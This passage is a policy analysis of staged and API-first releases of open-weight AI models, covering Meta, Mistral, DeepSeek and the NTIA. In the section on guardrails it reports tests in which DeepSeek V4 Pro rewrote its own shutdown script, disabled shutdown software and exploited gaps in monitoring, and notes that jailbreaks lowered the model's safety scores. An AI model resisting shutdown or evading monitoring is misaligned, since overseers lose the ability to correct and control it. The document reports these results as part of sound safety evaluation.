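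Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which contains the text of a July 2026 industry letter, makes a mainly economic case. It argues that open weights create competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as models, and stop customers from getting locked into one supplier. The letter's signatories include Mozilla, EleutherAI and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. The Open Source Initiative is not listed.

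The letter also warns that a few closed models would be single points of failure. In a recent example, according to ChinaTechNews.com, the US government briefly imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to temporarily disable two of its models. People who had built products on those models could do nothing about it. The power to withdraw a model, which is the main safety advantage of an API, is a serious weakness for customers.

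Defenders of staging can reduce the developer's power without giving up the API-only stage. Hugging Face suggested that an independent organisation could grant access for specific, well-justified projects. Solaiman and colleagues favoured a published end date, which would stop a developer from extending the stage for commercial reasons but would also leave it less free to extend the stage if the model turns out to be dangerous.

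### Hugging Face's mixed position

Hugging Face's position on staged release is mixed. The company argued strongly for open models, but it also offers gated downloads and told the NTIA that a more gradual spread of new applications helps people find problems earlier. It acknowledged the advantages of APIs, which let the developer monitor use, limit how much each user sends and add watermarks to the output.

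Hugging Face's comment described GPT-2, Meta's LLaMA and Stable Diffusion as staged releases to show that closed weights often become public, not to recommend the method. The examples also weaken the case for staged release, since LLaMA and Stable Diffusion leaked before their developers had planned to make the weights public.

Hugging Face also partly disagreed with the view that a release cannot be undone. A hosting platform can add warnings to a model, restrict access to it or remove it, which drastically reduces how many people get it. These measures would help more against casual misuse than against a determined attacker.

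### Meta's changing practice

Meta has tried most of the available methods.

| Date | Model | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | LLaMA | Gated download for researchers, then a leak |
| July 2023 and April 2024 | Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Weights on the day of the announcement |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta's own app and website only |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | API, no weights |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open models for laptops |
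| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Weights of Muse Spark 1.2, after more safety training |

The first LLaMA had no API stage. Kapoor and colleagues took its release as proof that developers can hardly enforce limits on who has a model once they hand out the weights. This problem applies much more to gated downloads than to APIs, where users never receive the weights.

Meta then became the best-known large company to publish weights immediately. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Meta released the first Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights, and Fortune (2026) described the model as mainly an in-house tool.

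Muse Spark 1.2 is the only model in the table that Meta offered through an API before publishing its weights. LLM Reference, a directory of language models, dates its launch to 5 August and lists Meta's API as the only way to buy access. Five days later, Meta launched Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as well, according to Fortune (2026). Meta published them 71 days after the API launch.

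Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model met the company's release thresholds, which cover the most severe risks. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by a team at Meta, explains that the extra training was meant to make the model harder to misuse without a hosted service's filters. The published model therefore differs slightly from the one people had been using through the API.

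Meta has not described those ten weeks as a safety stage or said that anything it saw in API traffic influenced the extra training. It may have wanted time to sell access first. The case shows that a large developer can host a model for ten weeks and still publish the weights, but it is not evidence that the wait made the release safer.

### What the NTIA recommended

The US government considered making staged release compulsory in 2024. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Department of Commerce to report on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. The NTIA, part of that department, asked the public for comments on how to define "open", how the risks of public weights compare with those of private ones, and how long an open model takes to match a closed one. It also asked which forms of access best balance benefit and risk, and which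 tests could inform a decision to publish.

One commenter, Anthony Barrett, asked for something nearly identical to an API stage. He wanted developers to withhold weights until a period of structured access had passed without substantial harm and they were confident enough in how they managed the risks.

NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists mandatory staged release as one possible restriction, alongside bans on publication, export controls and licences for companies that receive weights. In a staged release, the developer widens access over time while evaluating the effects. Restrictions might keep dangerous tools, such as models trained on biological data, away from people who would misuse them, and might stop rival countries from building on American work. But the NTIA expected restrictions to slow safety research, make advanced models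 less transparent and push talent and investment abroad. If other countries did not adopt similar rules, the risks would remain.

The NTIA weighed all these restrictions together and did not separately estimate the drawbacks of a short delay. But it said the drawbacks depend on the type and size of the restriction, which suggests that a few weeks of API-only access would do less harm than a ban. It also warned that badly chosen thresholds miss real harms. For example, the image models that people use to make child sexual abuse material are much smaller than the models the inquiry was about.

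NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict weights "at this time". It recommended that the government collect evidence about open and closed models, build the expertise to evaluate that evidence, and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. NTIA preferred this approach because it would preserve the benefits of openness while allowing a targeted response to specific risks. It acknowledged that monitoring would be expensive and could burden small companies.

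The weakness of this approach is that much of the evidence arrives after the weights are released, when the government can restrict the next model but not recall the current one. An API stage would produce some of the same evidence earlier. The NTIA advised against a mandate, but developers can still stage their releases voluntarily, and evidence from those stages would have been useful to the agency.

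### From the executive order to the industry letter

President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July supported open weights more actively. OpenAI welcomed the plan's view that open-weight models strengthen American leadership in AI and help academic research, and it published its own two weeks after the plan came out.

Chinese models complicated this policy. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, officials revived earlier efforts to effectively ban foreign open models. Within days the administration had settled on a narrower complaint. It supported open weights in general but accused Moonshot of training on an Anthropic model's outputs, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

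The industry letter supporting open-weight AI came out on 24 July. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others signed at first. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. It concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. It argues that prohibition is the wrong response, because defenders need models as capable as attackers' models. Amodei disputed the point about defenders but agreed with the letter about competition.

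In August the White House completed a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reported that nothing in it restricts open models once they are out, and that the question of Chinese models remained unresolved. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist for copying American models. The framework therefore does not require developers to offer an API before publishing weights.

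### Opposing a mandate and opposing a delay

The letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" but takes no position on whether a developer should offer an API first. A company's signature therefore does not show that it objects to voluntary staging. Meta signed in July and then held back the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 until October, while OpenAI and Google signed although most of their models are closed.

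A legal mandate has problems that a voluntary delay does not. It might violate the First Amendment, if Mozilla's argument is right. It would need a threshold for which models to cover, and an official or agency to decide when each stage could end. An American law would also bind Meta but not China's Moonshot, so users might switch to Chinese models while they waited for American ones.

The developers most willing to accept a voluntary delay may be those whose models least need it. A company racing a competitor can skip the API stage or end it early, and nobody can stop it. As an alternative, Zuckerberg has proposed that laboratories share partly trained models with the government, so that officials can start their review before the model is finished. This could shorten the wait for official tests, but it would not show how the public uses the finished model.

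## What an API stage reveals and how much time it buys

A developer can learn about the downloadable version of a model from how people use the hosted one only if the two behave alike. The downloadable version lacks the server's filters, and anyone can cheaply undo its safety training. Most of the risk of publishing the weights comes from use without these protections, but during an API stage the developer sees the model only with them in place.

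### A model with and without its filters

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) quantifies part of this difference. DeepSeek commissioned the test of its open-weight model, agreed the fee in advance and had no say over the findings. Concordia AI tested the August version of V4 Pro with and without extra guardrails. In one set of tests, the model had a chance to rewrite the script that would shut it down. It did so in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them, so a developer who watched only the guarded version would have seen this behavior less than a third as often.

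The exact percentages are uncertain because the model often showed signs of recognising the shutdown tests as tests. But another Chinese safety group had found something similar in October. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), DeepSeek's latest model could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring.

Concordia AI also attacked the model with jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around its safeguards, and adapted them as it went. Safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved the model's resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. Of the areas tested, biology is therefore where a filtered service is the least reliable guide to how the weights behave without guardrails.

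Concordia AI ran all of these tests through an API. A developer can learn how a hosted model behaves without filters by giving some testers access with the filters off. But the model those testers use still has its safety training, so a deliberately modified copy could behave worse than anything Concordia AI measured.

Public use can reveal rare failures that testing misses, because it involves far more requests. Suppose a model fails badly once in every million requests. A test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of finding the failure, while a public service that handles 100 million requests will produce it about 100 times. Somebody still has to notice those 100 cases in the logs. An API stage is best at revealing accidental failures, since ordinary users run into them without trying to hide anything. A competent misuser has good reason to avoid a monitored service, especially if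 the developer has already announced a release date for the weights.

### Testing the worst case

OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 without first offering them through a public API. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, describes how staff tested what a misuser could turn the models into. They fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared the results with other open and closed models.

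The modified models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for "high" capability in both fields. gpt-oss may have slightly increased what open-weight models could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish.

OpenAI postponed the release twice. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the research team had done something unexpected that would be worth the wait. In July he said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. At least the second postponement was for safety, but nobody outside the company could use the models in the meantime. An API would have allowed that at little extra risk, because OpenAI could have withdrawn it.

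For hazards that a developer already has in mind, this kind of test is much better evidence than API traffic, because it measures what a determined misuser could get out of the model and doesn't depend on misusers turning up. But the developer chooses what to test. OpenAI's study covered two fields, so it could not have revealed a danger in any other. Its reassuring result also applies only to models from 2025, which are far behind the open-weight models of late 2026.

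### What API logs can show about biology

Fears about pandemics depend on whether a model helps people do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled part of the work of making a virus. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that was not significant.

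The language-model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the trial is consistent with both no benefit and more than a doubling. It suggests that high scores on biology benchmarks overstate what a beginner can do in the lab, which matters for models like V4 Pro that beat human baselines on some of those benchmarks. But people now have much stronger models than the participants did, so the trial is weak reassurance about a release in 2026. It also does not settle Greenblatt's estimate of deaths, which concerned models that can significantly help amateurs.

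An API stage would have added little here. The developer could have seen in the logs which questions people asked, and a cluster of alarming ones might have justified closing accounts or delaying the weights, but it could not have seen whether anyone's cell cultures grew. An attack would also take months to prepare, so a few weeks of API access without an incident are almost no evidence that a model is safe in this respect. To measure the effect, a developer needs controlled trials with the filters off, and the trial here took most of a summer.

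### Mistral Large 4

The French developer Mistral came closer than most to the API stage that advocates of staged release describe. On 6 October 2026, it opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4, a one-trillion-parameter model, through its API and promised the weights by the end of the month. Until then, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would test the same model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. Their version was closer to the downloadable model than the filtered public preview was, which addresses much of the problem that Concordia AI's results show.

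There was good reason to test this model's hacking skills. The preview solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. On a test in which a model has to reproduce a real software flaw and then patch it, the preview scored 82%, the highest of any model, while several leading closed models scored near zero because they refused to do it. Mistral presents the preview's compliance as an advantage for defenders, who often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, but attackers need the same proof.

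Mistral continued training the preview model for three more weeks and published the updated weights later in October. It reports how the two versions compare on some measures.

| Measure | Preview | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a computer's command line) | 28% | 41% |
| Refusal of harmful cyber requests | 95% | 97% |

A rise from 28% to 41% in three weeks is large. Terminal-Bench tests command-line skill, which is useful for hacking, though it does not measure hacking itself. Mistral said the extra training had also greatly improved the model's defensive security work. What testers concluded in the first days about the limits of the model's abilities may therefore have been out of date by the release. Their findings about its weaknesses probably carried over better, since further training does not reliably remove weaknesses. Mistral worked with security companies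 throughout the period, so some of these companies may have tested later versions.

The higher refusal rate is good news for anyone who runs the model as published, but it is much less informative about how modified copies will behave. The partner results that Mistral highlights concern usefulness. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, found that the model detected vulnerabilities about as well as other frontier models, at an attractive cost. Readers could better judge the release if they knew what testers with reduced moderation could make the model do, and whether anything those testers found would have led Mistral to miss its planned release date.

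Meta also gave Muse Spark 1.2 extra training between the API launch and the publication of its weights, so Mistral's case is not unusual. Freezing the model during the API stage would make the findings apply to the released weights, but it would also stop the developer from fixing the problems it finds. A more practical rule is to repeat the worst-case tests on the exact weights the developer will release.

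### How long the gaps have been

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability. Defenders who can use closed models therefore usually get several months to prepare before an open-weight model catches up. An API stage extends this period. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for eleven days before publishing the weights, which extends a lag of four to seven months by 5% to 9%. Mistral's three weeks extend it by 10% to 17%, and Meta's 71 days with Muse Spark 1.2 extend it by 33% to 58%.

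The lag is an average, however, and an open-weight model can be ahead on particular tasks. Mistral Large 4 could do security work that closed services refused, so some defenders had no equivalent tool before October, and the API stage was their first chance to prepare.

Safety was at most one of several reasons for these gaps. Mistral announced a safety purpose but also used the time to collect customer feedback and finish training. Meta gave no safety reason. Kimi K3's eleven-day gap looks more like a product launch than a safety review, because it is long enough for Moonshot to win paying customers but too short for serious research on social effects. Defenders get the same number of days whatever the motive, but the motive greatly affects what the developer learns, because a company that is only selling early access has no particular reason to search its logs for hazards.

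### A model of who gets delayed

Withholding a model may also give skilled adversaries an advantage, if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a state agency or a rich criminal group can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or switch to a foreign model, which a volunteer who maintains free software often can't do.

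Commey's model turns this into arithmetic. Each group waits a random time for an adequate substitute, with a constant chance of finding one at any moment. If λ is the group's rate per year, the chance that it has a substitute after t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

In the baseline, λ, the yearly rate at which a group obtains a substitute for the model, is 0.95 for skilled adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After the weights have been withheld for a year, adversaries have a 61% chance of having a substitute, and defenders have a 50% chance. If both groups find the model equally useful, publishing the weights at that point adds more to defenders' capabilities than to adversaries'.

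After three weeks, the same formula gives about 5% for adversaries and 4% for defenders. The imbalance is tiny because almost everyone in both groups is still waiting. Commey's argument is therefore a weak objection to an API stage of a few weeks, though a serious one to withholding a model for years.

The model also includes opportunistic misusers, who would not go to much trouble to find a substitute, so nearly all of their misuse depends on publication. Skilled adversaries can remove default safeguards, but the safeguards still deter some opportunistic misusers.

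Commey compares four policies by their total benefits minus harms, giving less weight to those that come later. Open weights receive an extra penalty because nobody can recall them. The second column of figures shows how often each policy scored highest across 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen of the assumptions.

| Policy | Baseline score (higher is better) | Share of combinations where it is best |
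|---|---|---|
| Early access for selected defenders, then public weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate weights with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

These shares depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with a narrower range of assumptions and in 32.3% with a wider range. The baseline's best early-access period was 1.72 years, but Commey warns against taking this as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. All the inputs are illustrative. The model also assumes that the developer keeps to its announced date and that a substitute is either adequate or useless.

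Its most useful part for an API stage is a formula for the chance that a defender finishes deploying protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights come out:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the defender's deployment rate, λ is the adversaries' substitution rate and τ is the length of the period in years. Commey's baseline μ of 2.5 means a defender needs about five months on average to deploy. The table applies the formula to the actual gaps with λ at 0.95, first for that defender and then for one who needs two weeks on average.

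| Model | Time between API and weights | Chance if protection takes about five months | Chance if protection takes two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 11 days | 7% | 54% |
| Mistral Large 4 | About 3 weeks | 13% | 76% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 71 days | 35% | 96% |

For short periods, the defenders' speed matters far more than the adversaries'. If adversaries found substitutes in three months on average instead of a year, the 13% for Mistral Large 4 would fall only to 12%. An API stage of a few weeks can therefore be worthwhile for organisations that patch quickly, but does little for a hospital that updates its systems twice a year. The figures also somewhat overstate the benefit of a public API stage, because Commey's early access goes only to selected defenders, while a public API is also open to attackers, though with filters and under observation.

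### DeepSeek's release policy

Chinese developers have started to test more before they publish weights, although critics of delay often expect them to publish equivalent weights immediately. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, reports that Tencent had two outside firms test its Hy4 model before its release in November. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, and even Moonshot, the usual example of a developer that will not wait, hosted Kimi K3 for eleven days before publishing the weights.

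On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on severe risks. The company remains committed to open weights, but it now treats the hosted service and the weights as separate releases. A model cleared for the API is not automatically cleared for download, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Zhao (2026), in the Beijing News article *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, explains that evaluators ask what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the release channel reduce the risk enough. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, evaluators have to repeat the tests with the service-layer safeguards off. Concordia AI made this comparison a week earlier.

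DeepSeek then assigns the model to one of three tiers for each risk area by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* and ChinaTechNews.com describe the conditions.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard safety assessment |
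| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the closed frontier | Analyse the risk against DeepSeek's red lines, reduce it, consider a phased rollout and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | Meet a stricter test: documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, plus the committee's approval |

The red lines are the levels of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that a model's overall benchmark ranking does not determine its tier, so a mediocre model that is unusually good at one dangerous task can still be placed in L3.

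No tier requires an API stage. L2 comes closest, with a requirement to consider a phased rollout. In L3, DeepSeek could offer a model through its API until it has the evidence needed to publish the weights. The policy would have changed little for V4 Pro, since Concordia AI found the model's dangerous capabilities to be below those of the best open-weight models in every area it tested, which points to L1 in all of them.

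DeepSeek enforces the policy itself. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management, product, safety and other teams, and invites outside experts only when necessary. The company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits. It has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins, but it does promise to state in each model's documentation which risks it evaluated and why it published the model. The policy was only days old in early December, so there was no record yet of DeepSeek holding back weights it wanted to release.

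It is now harder to argue that Chinese laboratories will publish weights immediately whatever anyone else does. DeepSeek, the best-known of them, has said in writing that it may keep its most capable weights private, though no American law or treaty required it to. The argument still holds for rivals without a similar policy and for DeepSeek's own L1 models, which it sees no reason to delay. DeepSeek's caution also depends on what those rivals release. If another laboratory publishes a stronger model, the line between L1 and L2 moves up, and DeepSeek can then use its standard assessment to release weights that would have needed the committee's approval the day before.
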